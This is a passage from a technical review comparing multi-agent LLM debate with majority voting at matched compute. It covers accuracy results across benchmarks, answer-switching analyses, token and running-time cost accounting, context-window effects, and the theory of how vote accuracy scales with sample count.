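Newer models may also change their answers less than the urn model assumes. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, ran debates on opinion questions with models including three versions of GPT-5.6. Debaters kept their original option in at least 92% of comparisons. These questions have no correct answer, so the result may not carry over to science questions.

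Another objection is that agents needn't give every message equal weight. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that expected accuracy rises when agents weight messages by confidence, provided confidence is even slightly informative about correctness. In practice, this requires good confidence scores and agents that use them. *The Cost of Consensus* reports extreme overconfidence in every setting tested and finds that debate made confidence a worse guide to correctness.

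Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, tested confidence scores in the prompts of four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The scores changed average accuracy by −1.4 to +1.1 points compared with plain debate. They got better results with a filter that passes on only the answers that disagree most with one another and with the majority. The filter, combined with the confidence scores and a reminder of the last vote, beat plain debate by 2 to 10 points and a majority vote by 1 to 6 points. Filtering uses a model call in every round, so the lead over voting is evidence for debate only if the vote gets as many calls.

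Choi and colleagues measured how much debate could gain from better judgement. In one version, an agent that reached the correct answer kept it in all later rounds. After five rounds with Qwen, this version averaged 83% accuracy, compared with 71% for plain debate and 77% for the vote, but it requires the answer key. A version that doesn't need the key, in which agents keep an answer that matches the majority, reached 76% after two rounds, no better than taking the vote at the start.

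### Nine votes against three rounds of debate

The vote by Choi and colleagues used less compute than the debates. Ferreira and colleagues ran the stricter comparison. For each of 23 open-weight models, they compared a three-round debate among three agents with a vote over nine independent answers from the same model. The table gives average accuracy over all 23 models.

| Questions | Single agent | Debate | Nine votes |
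|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 55.5% | 60.8% | 62.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.1% | 54.3% | 54.9% |

On GPQA Diamond, debate beat a single agent by 5.2 points, and nine votes beat a single agent by 5.8. Debate therefore scored 0.6 points below voting, with a 95% interval for the difference from −2.2 to +1.0. Debate had led by 3.2 points before the researchers lifted a token cap that cut off long reasoning. The 0.6-point estimate pools 23 models, so it is far more precise than the MASLab comparison, which had a margin of error of about 7 points. With models like these, debate is unlikely to have an average advantage of more than a point.

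There is little sign that the average hides a mix of models that debate well and models that debate badly. On GPQA, the difference between debate and voting was not significant for 19 of the 23 models. Of the other four, two did better with debate and two with voting. Debate also does not improve relative to voting as questions get harder, since voting also led on MMLU-Pro.

### How debate can repair errors and still not win

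In these experiments, debate led agents to change a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of agent-question pairs, and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%. Individual agents therefore became more accurate, contrary to the martingale theorem.

Many of these corrections don't change the final vote. If three agents answer C, C and B, and the third switches to C after reading the others, debate has corrected an error, but C would have won the vote anyway. A correction improves the team's answer only if it helps overturn a wrong result. Debate did this fairly often, overturning 43% of wrong first-round majorities in single-model teams and 64% in teams of different models.

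Extra samples can also correct an early mistake, even if no agent notices it. In the muon example, the model answers C half the time and B 30% of the time. Suppose the first three answers are B, B and C. Six more independent answers would add, on average, three votes for C and 1.8 for B. The expected totals would then be 4 for C and 3.8 for B, so the vote will often switch to C, the correct answer.

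Ferreira and colleagues also varied the number of rounds for ten teams of three different models. Round 1 is a vote over the three models' first answers.

| Rounds | Arithmetic | GSM8K | MMLU | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.5% | 91.7% | 74.1% | 79.2% | 84.6% |
| 2 | 98.3% | 93.2% | 76.4% | 81.0% | 87.2% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 94.0% | 76.8% | 79.6% | 87.4% |
| 4 | 99.2% | 94.3% | 77.0% | 79.7% | 87.5% |
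| 5 | 99.2% | 94.5% | 75.6% | 78.6% | 87.0% |

The first exchange adds 2.6 points, and the next three, each of which takes three more calls, add nothing on balance. The effect was strongest for the weakest teams, which rose from 61.5% to 74.2% after one exchange and then lost some of the gain. A debate should probably stop after one revision.

### Rethinking without peers

Even the gain from the first exchange may come from having a second attempt at the question rather than from reading other answers. Hao and colleagues separated the two effects by giving five GPT-4o agents the same MMLU-Pro questions under three conditions. After its first answer, each agent either reconsidered alone, saw only the other agents' chosen options, or saw their full reasoning as well. The figures for individual accuracy and changed answers cover the 1,040 questions on which the agents had disagreed, while those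 for the vote cover all 4,900.

| Condition | Changed answers | Individual accuracy | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | – | 36.9% | 76.2% |
| Reconsider alone | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.4% |
| See peers' options | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.2% |
| See peers' reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.4% |

Reconsidering an answer without seeing the others produced more than half of the improvement in individual accuracy and all of the improvement in the vote. Compared with this, reading the others' full reasoning used 57% more tokens and left the vote's accuracy unchanged, with 107 group answers changing from wrong to right and 107 from right to wrong. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy is ±0.6 percentage points.

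Reading peers' reasoning corrected no more errors than it caused. In 487 cases, an agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone and when it saw only the options, but adopted a peer's answer after reading the reasoning. The agent switched from wrong to right in 146 of these cases, from right to wrong in 166, and from one wrong answer to another in 175.

The agents disagreed on 105 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. On those questions, they changed 39% of their answers when they reconsidered alone and 51% after reading the others' reasoning. Attributing every change in a debate to discussion would therefore greatly exaggerate its effect on GPQA too. The study covers only one round among copies of one model at temperature 0, which limits how much the agents could learn from one another.

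*The Cost of Consensus* includes an unusual control in which agents read reasoning about unrelated problems. Ten agents worked for three rounds on difficult mathematics and MMLU questions.

| Model and questions | Read peers | Read unrelated reasoning | Revise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, mathematics | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
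| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Revising alone beat reading peers in all six cases, and the differences from the best control were significant in all but the two Llama cases. The debate was at some disadvantage because each agent saw at most 140 tokens of each peer's reasoning, which may have left out the step that would have exposed a mistake.

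In the Qwen results on mathematics, agents improved individually after reading their peers' answers, but their vote did worse than when they revised alone. They abandoned 7% of their correct answers and fixed 19% of their wrong ones. After reading, 84% agreed on the leading answer, compared with 73% after revising alone. A vote works best when errors are scattered, and reading other answers tends to concentrate them on one option.

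### Teams of different models

Most of these debates were among copies of one model, which tend to make the same mistakes. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) argues for using different models instead. This is the most promising reply to the sampling critique, because a model from another developer may supply information that no number of copies of one model would produce.

Nguyen and colleagues give a formula for the cost of similarity. If *N* responses are equally reliable and the correlation between any two is *ρ*, averaging them is worth only

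*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent responses. Nine responses with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 raises that to 3.5. But the formula describes averaging, not discussion, so a vote over several different models should benefit in the same way.

Choi and colleagues show that the pooled belief of a team of different models is still a martingale if all the agents read one another and have equally full urns. But if the better models have fuller urns, the update rule implies that the agents' average accuracy will rise, because the better models will shift less than the weaker ones.

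Ferreira and colleagues compared mixed teams with votes among the same models, in the same proportions and with the same number of calls. Their results are averages over arithmetic, GSM8K, MMLU and common-sense questions.

| Team | Number of teams | Debate | Vote | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models | 80 | 88.4% | 89.4% | −1.04 (−1.61 to −0.52) |
| Two models, stronger one twice | 15 | 83.0% | 85.7% | −2.68 (−5.33 to −0.65) |
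| Two models, weaker one twice | 15 | 79.8% | 81.4% | −1.63 (−4.62 to +1.02) |
| Four models, strongest one twice | 20 | 91.9% | 91.8% | +0.04 (−0.39 to +0.50) |
| Four models, weakest one twice | 20 | 90.5% | 90.0% | +0.56 (−0.34 to +1.41) |

Debate among the 80 three-model teams scored about a point lower than voting, and 0.93 points lower on a second sample of questions. Debate beat voting in only 83 of the 320 combinations of team and task, though many of the rest were ties. Mixing models was still worthwhile. In 19 combinations, a team of weak or middling models beat its best member by at least 10 points. In those cases, debate gained 13.5 points over the best member and voting gained 16.4.

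Debate beat voting in a few cases. Teams of three strong models beat their matched vote by 0.44 points, a statistically significant gain but less than one question in 200. The largest win was on MMLU, where teams of four models, with the weakest included twice, beat voting by 2.8 points. A plausible explanation is that the weakest model gets two of the five votes in every round of sampling, while in a debate it can adopt better models' answers. But this is one of 20 combinations of team type and task, and chance alone would produce a lead that large in at least one of them about 6% of the time. The same teams lost to voting on GSM8K by 1.25 points.

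If the problem is that weak models have too many votes, weighting the votes is another remedy, and it takes less compute than debate. The researchers weighted each vote by the log-odds of the model's accuracy when working alone, adjusted for the number of options. The four-model teams then scored 0.5 points lower with debate than with the weighted vote. Measuring each model's accuracy requires some questions with known answers, and for these teams the researchers used the test questions themselves, which favours the vote.

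None of the mixed teams was tested on GPQA. The main evidence on that benchmark comes from a small test in *Beyond Solo and Consistency*, where a three-model debate beat a lower-compute vote over the same models on GPQA but lost to it on MMLU-Pro. Different models might improve one another's answers on specialist science but not on easier questions.

### Picking out the questions that need debate

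Debate and voting succeed on partly different questions, so a system could vote by default and debate only where that helps. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* measured the possible gain with two 8-billion-parameter models on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. Always choosing the right method for each question, either a three-sample vote or a two-agent debate, would have beaten the better single method by 12 points with Llama and 9 with Ministral. Some of that gain is luck, because two runs of the same vote would also succeed on different questions.

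The obvious signal for when to debate is disagreement among the first answers. The Llama results show how well it works:

| Three sampled answers | Questions | Vote correct | Debate correct | Debate fixes the vote | Debate spoils the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 52% | 51% | 17 | 18 |
| Two agree | 99 | 43% | 40% | 14 | 17 |
| All different | 74 | 16% | 35% | 16 | 2 |

When all three answers differ, debate is likely to help more than it hurts, because the vote is usually wrong and there are few correct results to overturn. But in 31 of the 47 questions that debate corrected, at least two answers had agreed, and among questions of that kind debate turned a slightly larger number from right to wrong. The samples had agreed unanimously on a wrong answer in 17 of the 47 corrected questions, or 36%, although the paper's abstract gives the share as 66%. Debating only when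 all three answers differed raised accuracy by 1.3 points with Llama and 1.7 with Ministral, and neither gain was statistically significant.

Asking the model to doubt itself did not help identify the unanimous answers that were wrong. The researchers asked Llama for one reason why each unanimous answer might be wrong, then asked whether it wanted to change the answer. It changed all 127, including the 66 that were correct. The wording of the prompt may have encouraged it to change them.

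Yoa and colleagues use the model's internal confidence instead. A lead agent answers first, and the system stops there if the probabilities of its answer tokens suggest high confidence. Otherwise, the lead agent consults one peer at a time, starting with a critic, until its confidence is high enough. The system uses about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single agent, and the researchers report higher accuracy than static debate or voting.

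They also prove that accuracy rises by at least *uρδ*, where *u* is the share of questions on which the lead agent is unsure, *ρ* is the chance that a consulted peer has a sound answer, and *δ* is the improvement from reading one. If the lead agent is unsure on 30% of questions, peers have a sound answer half the time, and reading one raises accuracy by 20 percentage points, the overall gain is at least 3 points. But the proof assumes that agents benefit from sound answers and lose nothing, on average, from unsound ones. That assumption is in dispute, and the GPT-4o agents often switched from right to wrong after reading their peers' answers.

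Confidence also can't identify the questions on which the lead agent is sure but wrong. When the agent is unsure, adaptive voting is a natural alternative to selective debate, since it draws extra samples on the same questions. The MuSiQue study compared debate only with a vote that stopped at three samples. When those three all differ, no answer leads, and a few more samples might have closed much of the gap between voting and debate.

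## How compute is counted, and what reading costs

Ferreira and colleagues gave debate and voting nine calls each and found them about equally accurate on GPQA Diamond. But debaters also read one another's answers, so the same number of calls doesn't mean the same amount of compute. Researchers measure compute in calls, generated tokens, all tokens (read and written), arithmetic operations, running time or price. Calls are the crudest of these units, since a reviewer's one-line approval counts as much as a full chain of thought. The unit determines how many samples voting gets in a matched control, and can change which method looks more efficient.

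### What a debate reads

Suppose *n* agents debate for *R* rounds, the question has *q* tokens, each answer has *L* tokens, and every agent keeps the whole conversation. In round *r*, an agent reads the question and *n* answers from each of the *r* − 1 earlier rounds, or *q* + *n*(*r* − 1)*L* tokens. Adding this up over all agents and rounds, the debate reads

*nRq* + *n*²*L* · *R*(*R* − 1)/2 tokens

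and writes *nRL*. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate*, derive the same expression without the question term. The number of agents is squared because each new agent is both another reader and another author whom everyone else has to read.

With three agents, three rounds, a 200-token question and 600-token answers, the debate reads 1,800 tokens of question and 16,200 tokens of earlier answers, 18,000 in all, and writes 5,400. Nine independent samples read 1,800 tokens and write 5,400. The totals are 23,400 and 7,200, so the debate uses 3.25 times as many tokens. In general, the ratio is

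1 + *nL*(*R* − 1)/(2(*q* + *L*)).

It rises to 8.5 with ten agents instead of three. With three agents and three rounds, it approaches 4 as answers become much longer than the question.

Showing agents only the latest round of answers would cut the earlier answers they read in the example debate from 16,200 tokens to 10,800, according to the formula in *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (2026). This would lower the ratio to 2.5. The paper's masking method offsets some of that saving because each agent first reads all the answers to judge which ones to trust, then rereads the ones it kept.

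### Measured costs

Ferreira and colleagues counted the tokens in every stored conversation from their 23 models. The table shows the ratio of tokens used in a three-round debate among three agents to tokens used in nine votes.

| Task | Generated tokens | All tokens | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.18 | 2.34 | 1.34 |
| GSM8K | 0.84 | 3.36 | 1.32 |
| MMLU | 0.93 | 3.51 | 1.74 |
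| Common sense | 1.10 | 3.80 | 1.82 |
| Writing biographies | 1.26 | 4.09 | 1.95 |
| Average | 1.06 | 3.42 | 1.61 |

The average of 3.42 is close to the 3.25 in the example, and the debaters read about ten times as much as the voters, also in line with the example. The figure for biographies exceeds the theoretical limit of 4 because the debaters wrote 26% more text than the voters. Running time rose much less than token count. On a workstation with two graphics cards, a set of questions took 20 minutes on average with debate and 12 with voting.

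Shortening the messages that agents pass to each other reduces token use, but reading them still takes many tokens. In *The Cost of Consensus*, debates with shortened messages used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as the same agents revising alone. Wu and colleagues turned the debate history into an image, which a vision model can read in far fewer tokens. On GSM8K, this cut a debate among three agents over five rounds from 59,200 tokens to 4,500. The image version was also more accurate, but the text version had exceeded its context window by the last round and lost part of its history, so the accuracy comparison is uneven.

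### What prompt caching changes

A model computes internal values for each token it reads and uses them to process later tokens. If a server stores these values, it can reuse them when a new call begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one. This is called prompt caching, and providers often charge less for cached text.

Caching reduces the input processed for both methods. The vote's nine samples share one question, so the server processes 200 tokens of input instead of 1,800. A debater's prompt in round 3 begins with its own conversation from round 2, so the server needs to process only its two peers' new answers. At best, the server processes the question once and then *n*(*n* − 1)(*R* − 1)*L* tokens of peers' answers, or 7,200 in the example. The totals, including the text written, are 12,800 tokens for the debate and 5,600 for the vote, a ratio of 2.3. Caching removes about half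 of the debate's extra tokens per call, and the number of input tokens processed grows in proportion to the number of extra rounds instead of with its square.

The remaining reading is hard to avoid because a token's stored values depend on all the text before it, so two agents that read the same answer after different conversations need different values. *KVCOMM* (2025) adjusts stored values to fit a new conversation, which works because they tend to be similar across contexts. In *LatentRemedy* (2026), two agents had conflicting tasks based on the same text, and reusing values without adjustment cut accuracy on one task from 85.9% to 2.3%. When the model could reason before answering, it recovered to nearly 80% of its normal accuracy. Debaters all have the same task, so reuse should reduce their accuracy less. According to *Think Before You Speak* (2026), earlier methods of this kind also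 work only between copies of the same model, so teams that mix models can't use them.

A simpler remedy is to give every agent the same transcript, with the answers in the same order. The server would then process each answer once for the whole group, and the example debate would process only 1.6 times as many tokens as the vote.

### How an estimate of running time treats reading

Reading is faster than writing because a model can process a whole prompt at once but writes one token at a time. For each new token, the hardware has to fetch the model's weights from memory again. Wunderlich and colleagues, whose tests favoured mixture-of-agents over voting, measured compute with an estimate of running time that includes this difference:

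1. For both reading and writing, they estimate the time for arithmetic, assuming two operations per parameter per token.
2. They also estimate the time needed to fetch the weights. Reading needs one fetch per call, while writing needs one per token. The hardware handles 16 sequences at once, and these share each fetch.
3. Arithmetic and fetching happen at the same time, so only the slower one counts.
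4. They add the time for reading to the time for writing.

On eight Nvidia A100 processors, a 70-billion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter takes about 0.014 milliseconds to read a token, limited by arithmetic, and about 0.176 milliseconds to write one, limited by fetching parameters from memory. Writing one token takes as long as reading 12.5. By this estimate, the example debate takes 1.20 seconds per question and the nine votes take 0.97 seconds, so the debate takes only 1.23 times as long.

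The next table compares the units, assuming no caching. The price row assumes that written tokens cost four times as much as read ones. The last column gives the number of votes that would use as much compute as the debate, measured in each unit.

| Unit | Nine votes | Debate | Ratio | Votes at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 9 | 9 | 1.00 | 9 |
| Generated tokens | 5,400 | 5,400 | 1.00 | 9 |
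| Estimated running time | 0.97 s | 1.20 s | 1.23 | 11 |
| Price, in read tokens | 23,400 | 39,600 | 1.69 | 15 |
| All tokens | 7,200 | 23,400 | 3.25 | 29 |
| Arithmetic operations | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 3.3 × 10¹⁵ | 3.25 | 29 |

A matched control could therefore have anywhere from 9 to 29 samples. In the muon example, a vote was right 73% of the time with 9 samples and 87% with 25, so a debate that beat the smaller vote could lose to the larger one.

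The running-time estimate favours methods that read a lot and write little, but this advantage shrinks as the hardware gets busier. If 64 sequences share each fetch instead of 16, writing a token takes only about three times as long as reading one, and the debate takes 1.9 times as long as the vote. From about 200 sequences, reading and writing take the same time per token, and the ratio of debate to vote returns to 3.25. The formulas also leave out the time to fetch the stored values of earlier tokens, which grows with the length of the conversation and so adds more time to debate. Wunderlich and colleagues acknowledge that real running times may differ from their estimates.

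Their choice of unit doesn't explain why mixture-of-agents beat voting, though, because changing the unit changes only the measured compute, not the accuracy. Their mixture with three proposers and two layers was more accurate than voting at any size they tested. With the example's token counts, it would use as much compute as 4.2 votes when measured by estimated running time, or 6.3 when measured by all tokens. Counting all tokens would mainly widen the range of small compute budgets in which voting is the better choice.

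### When reading and thinking share a window

A model's context window limits the total number of tokens it can read and write in one call. Caching makes reading cheaper, but cached text still takes up room in the window. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, based a theory of debate on this limit. Suppose the window holds *W* tokens and each agent reads the question and one message of *m* tokens from each of its *n* − 1 peers. It reads *H* = *q* + (*n* − 1)*m* tokens, which leaves

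*g* = *W* − *H* − *c*

tokens to think, where *c* is a small fixed overhead. Each extra agent adds a vote but takes *m* tokens of thinking room from all the others.

To find the best group size, the researchers first measure how accurate a single agent is when they cap its answer at various lengths. They fit the curve

*β* = *p*<sub>max</sub> *g*<sup>κ</sup>/(*g*<sup>κ</sup> + *g*<sub>0</sub><sup>κ</sup>).

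Accuracy is near zero when there is too little room for a solution, rises steeply around *g*<sub>0</sub>, and levels off at *p*<sub>max</sub>. The value of *g*<sub>0</sub> is close to the length of a typical solution, and the exponent κ sets the steepness of the rise.

A vote also depends on how often the agents agree on a wrong answer. If a share *c*<sub>w</sub> of wrong answers go to the most popular wrong one, the correct answer leads it by

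*δ* = *β* − *c*<sub>w</sub>(1 − *β*).

Agents also tend to fail on the same questions. For *n* votes with correlation *ρ*, the theory uses the same formula as *Hear Both Sides* for the number of effective votes: *n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n*/(1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1)). The best group size maximises *δ*√*n*<sub>eff</sub>. If *δ* is negative, extra votes lower accuracy.

The researchers' measurements for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K provide a worked example. The average question has 128 tokens, a message has 320 and the overhead is 64. The fitted curve has *p*<sub>max</sub> = 87.4%, *g*<sub>0</sub> = 256 and κ = 6.9, while *ρ* is about 0.35 and *c*<sub>w</sub> about 0.4. With a window of 2,000 tokens, the theory gives these values:

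| Agents | Tokens read by each | Room to think | Accuracy of each | Effective votes | *δ*√*n*<sub>eff</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 1,808 | 87.4% | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 768 | 1,168 | 87.4% | 1.8 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 1,088 | 848 | 87.4% | 2.0 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 1,408 | 528 | 86.8% | 2.1 | 1.18 |
| 6 | 1,728 | 208 | 16.8% | 2.2 | −0.24 |

Accuracy peaks at five agents. A sixth leaves each agent with fewer tokens than a typical solution needs, and accuracy falls sharply. Six independent voters would avoid this because each would still have 1,808 tokens for reasoning.

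In tests, choosing the group size with this rule gave accuracy an average of 1.4 points lower than the best size in hindsight. The gap was 26.8 points when always using the largest group and 4.1 points when always using one agent. The rule requires no trial debates, since both *ρ* and the accuracy curve come from agents working alone.

However many agents vote, the number of effective votes can't exceed 1/*ρ*. The measured correlations *ρ* ranged from 0.34 to 0.80. On MMLU-Pro they were between 0.42 and 0.67, so even an unlimited number of votes would be worth only 1.5 to 2.4 independent votes. This limit applies to a whole test rather than a single question, because samples from one model are independent once the question is fixed. The correlation arises because the model finds some questions much easier than others.

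### Voting and debate in 980 settings

The theory also gives a condition for when reading is worth the room it takes. Let *φ* be the fraction of its maximum accuracy that an agent reaches with a given amount of room, and let Δ*p* be the amount by which reading raises that maximum. Debate can beat a vote among the same number of agents only if

Δ*p* · *φ*(*g*) > *p*<sub>max</sub>(*φ*(*g*<sub>vote</sub>) − *φ*(*g*)),

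where *g*<sub>vote</sub> is the room available to an agent that reads only the question. In the example with five agents, reading needs to raise maximum accuracy by only about 0.6 points. With six agents, no possible gain would be enough.

To measure Δ*p*, Nguyen and colleagues let agents read one peer's answer and gave them plenty of room to think. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 2.0 points on GSM8K and 3.8 on MMLU-Pro, while Falcon3-7B's rose by 2.3 and 4.1 points. Whether reading a peer's answer can help may therefore depend on the model, even when agents have plenty of room to think.

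They then compared voting with debate for five models with up to 12 billion parameters, on four sets of questions, with seven window sizes and groups of two to eight agents. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of the 980 settings. Voting was significantly better in 57% of settings and debate in 0.5%, with no clear difference in the rest. Debate had the advantage of a round of revision, so it made about twice as many calls as voting.

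The 93% figure makes debate look worse than it is. The windows held 1,200 to 6,500 tokens, and many settings put more agents in them than a sensible designer would. Averaged over all settings, voting scored 69.3% and debate 55.0%. With its best group size for each window, debate scored 67.8%, and a vote among the same number of agents scored 69.4%.

In the smallest window, voting beat debate by 42 points on average, or by about 14 after excluding settings in which debaters had only the minimum of 64 tokens to think. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the gap was below one point at 6,000 tokens and stayed within random variation up to 32,000. A typical GSM8K solution takes about 260 tokens, so once every agent has that much room left, reading no longer displaces useful thinking. Reading still uses tokens, so voting reaches the same accuracy with fewer.

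This helps explain why Wunderlich and colleagues found the opposite ranking, since their agents could read more without having less room to think. Neither study used reasoning models, whose chains of thought can run to thousands of tokens and could fill even a large context window. None of the 980 settings included GPQA.

### When a team beats one stronger agent

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, January 2026) presents a theory that compares giving a fixed token budget to one agent, which can then think for longer, with dividing it among many agents. In the simplest layout, a star, *N* agents each spend *x* tokens on the problem and send an *m*-token message to one aggregator. The team uses *N*(*x* + 2*m*) tokens, because each message is counted once when the sender writes it and again when the aggregator reads it. An aggregator with a context window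 of *W* tokens can read at most *W*/*m* messages, so a 2,000-token window holds only six messages of 320 tokens.

A tree avoids this limit. Small groups vote, then pass their results to the next level for another vote, and so on. With groups of *b*, the compute per agent is roughly *x* + 2*mb*/(*b* − 1), which for groups of three includes three message lengths instead of two. But communication errors accumulate from level to level. For yes-or-no questions, a majority vote among three weak agents with independent errors makes their average lead over chance 1.5 times as large. The lead still grows if fewer than one message in six arrives with its answer reversed. Above that error rate, the loss outweighs the gain at every level, and a deep tree ends up no better than guessing.

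Shared mistakes slow this growth. With perfect communication and a correlation of *ρ*, each vote among three multiplies a small lead by 1.5 − 0.5*ρ*. At *ρ* = 0.35, the lead grows by a factor of 1.325 each time the number of agents triples, or about 1.19 each time it doubles. Liu and colleagues write *s* for the exponent of this growth (here 0.26) and *β* for the corresponding exponent when one agent gets more compute. This *β* is different from the one in the window theory. They prove that a growing team beats the best single agent on the same budget only if *s* > *β*. In this example, the team wins only if doubling one agent's compute would raise its lead by less than 19%.

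The "single agent" in this theory can spend its compute on repeated samples and a vote, so the rule doesn't favour teams over self-consistency. Liu and colleagues checked the predictions only in simulations that followed the theory's own assumptions, and the exponents apply only while agents are weak. Their accuracy curve rises from the first token, whereas Nguyen and colleagues found that real models need a minimum length before they get much right. An S-shaped curve fitted Nguyen and colleagues' measurements far better.

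### How hidden limits distort comparisons

Software limits can change which method appears to perform best. A debate's transcript grows with every round, and if it fills the context window, the agents have no room to reply and return empty answers, which count as wrong. This happened to five of the 23 models that Ferreira and colleagues tested. All five write long chains of thought and initially had windows of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. In debates among seven agents, Qwen3.5-27B left at least 93% of its final answers empty on three of the tasks.

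These failures made debate look worse relative to voting. Across 276 comparisons, debate scored 1.84 points below voting, but the gap was only 0.06 points after the researchers repeated the affected runs with a 131,000-token window. On GPQA, Qwen3.5-27B's score rose from 24% with a 16,000-token window to 82% with the larger one.

A different limit produced debate's apparent 3.2-point lead on GPQA Diamond. The software was meant to raise the cap for reasoning models to 40,960 tokens, but it identified them by name and missed eight, which kept the default of 4,096. Many of their independent samples stopped mid-derivation, and for some models as few as 60% of the votes contained a readable answer. Debaters had the same cap, but in later rounds they could read a peer's finished answer and reach a conclusion sooner. With the full allowance, voting gained up to 34 points with individual models,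 and debate's overall lead disappeared.

The corrected comparison was still slightly uneven. By round 3, some prompts had grown to between 100,000 and 112,000 tokens, leaving 19,000 to 31,000 tokens for the reply instead of the intended 40,960. Ferreira and colleagues advise using a context window at least as large as the number of agents times the number of rounds times the token allowance per answer. For three agents, three rounds and 40,960 tokens per answer, that is about 369,000 tokens.

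Token caps may have affected results in other studies too. *The Cost of Consensus* raised its cap from 350 to 1,024 tokens for MMLU after the lower cap led to badly formatted answers, especially from Ministral, but kept the 350-token cap for mathematics. On mathematics, Ministral did much worse after reading its peers' responses than after revising alone, and truncated answers could account for part of that gap.

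In the corrected GPQA runs, debate and voting were nearly equal in accuracy, and which is more efficient can depend on whether compute is counted in total tokens or running time. The median debate wrote 0.6 times as many tokens as the nine votes, because agents wrote less after reading their peers' answers. If their first answers were as long as the independent samples and their later ones 40% as long, the debate would use three times as many tokens in total as the vote, but about a fifth less running time by the estimate of Wunderlich and colleagues. The running-time advantage is doubtful in practice, however, because the estimate leaves out the time needed to fetch stored values, which is large when prompts reach 100,000 tokens.

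## Whether more samples reliably help

Comparisons at a fixed budget usually assume that voting over more samples is at least as good as voting over fewer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states the usual view that accuracy "improves monotonically" with the number of samples, though with diminishing returns after about 40. This is broadly true of questions on which the model's most probable answer is correct. A test as hard as GPQA Diamond also has many questions on which that answer is wrong, and there a large enough vote is almost certain to be wrong too.

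### What a vote converges to

Many different chains of thought can end in the same answer. Adding up their probabilities gives *π*(*y*|*x*), the model's overall probability of giving answer *y* to question *x*. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, prove that as the number of samples grows, the accuracy of a vote on a test with *m* questions tends to

(1/*m*) Σ<sub>i</sub> 1[*y*<sub>i</sub> = argmax<sub>y</sub> *π*(*y*|*x*<sub>i</sub>)],

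where *y*<sub>i</sub> is the correct answer to question *x*<sub>i</sub>, and the bracket counts 1 if the model's most probable answer is correct and 0 if not. The limit is therefore the share of questions on which the model's favourite answer is right.

The speed depends on the gap *δ* between the probabilities of the two most likely answers. If there are |*A*| possible answers, the chance that a vote over *n* samples misses the favourite is at most

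|*A*| e<sup>−*nδ*²/2</sup>.

In the muon example, *δ* is 0.2 and there are four options, so the bound falls below 5% at 220 samples. The number actually needed is about 50, so the bound is loose, but it shows that halving the gap roughly quadruples the samples needed. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reaches the same inverse-square rule by a different estimate. On a whole test, the most common answer to most questions settles early, and later changes in accuracy depend on the few questions whose top answers are nearly tied.

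The proof holds whether or not the model's most common answer is correct. If the muon model gave the wrong answer B 50% of the time and the correct answer C 30% of the time, a vote over 50 samples would return B about 95% of the time. A single sample would do better, because it would be correct 30% of the time.

### How accuracy can rise and then fall

Suppose a test has two possible answers per question, and a model is right with probability 0.9 on 60% of the questions and 0.4 on the other 40%.

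| Samples | Accuracy on the easier questions | Accuracy on the harder questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 72.4% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 72.2% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 26.7% | 70.6% |
| 25 | 100.0% | 15.4% | 66.2% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

Increasing the number of samples from one to three adds 4.3 points to total accuracy through gains on the easier questions and subtracts 1.9 through losses on the harder ones. Increasing it from three to five adds only 1.2 points from the easier questions, where little room for improvement remains, and subtracts 1.4 from the harder ones. With 11 or more samples, the vote is less accurate than a single sample.

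Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, worked out when this happens. If a share *α* of the questions has success rate *p*<sub>1</sub> above one half and the rest have *p*<sub>2</sub> below it, a curve that rises and then falls peaks near

*K*\* = 2 ln[*α*(2*p*<sub>1</sub> − 1) / ((1 − *α*)(1 − 2*p*<sub>2</sub>))] / ln[*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) / (*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>))].

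The formula for the peak is correct. For the mixture above, it gives 3.65, and the best odd number of samples is indeed 3. However, one theorem in the paper wrongly implies that this mixture improves with every extra sample, because its proof reverses an inequality.

With other mixtures of easy and hard questions, accuracy falls first and then rises. If the model is right 85% of the time on 40% of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest, accuracy drops from 40% with one sample to about 39% with three, then climbs back towards 40% as more are added.

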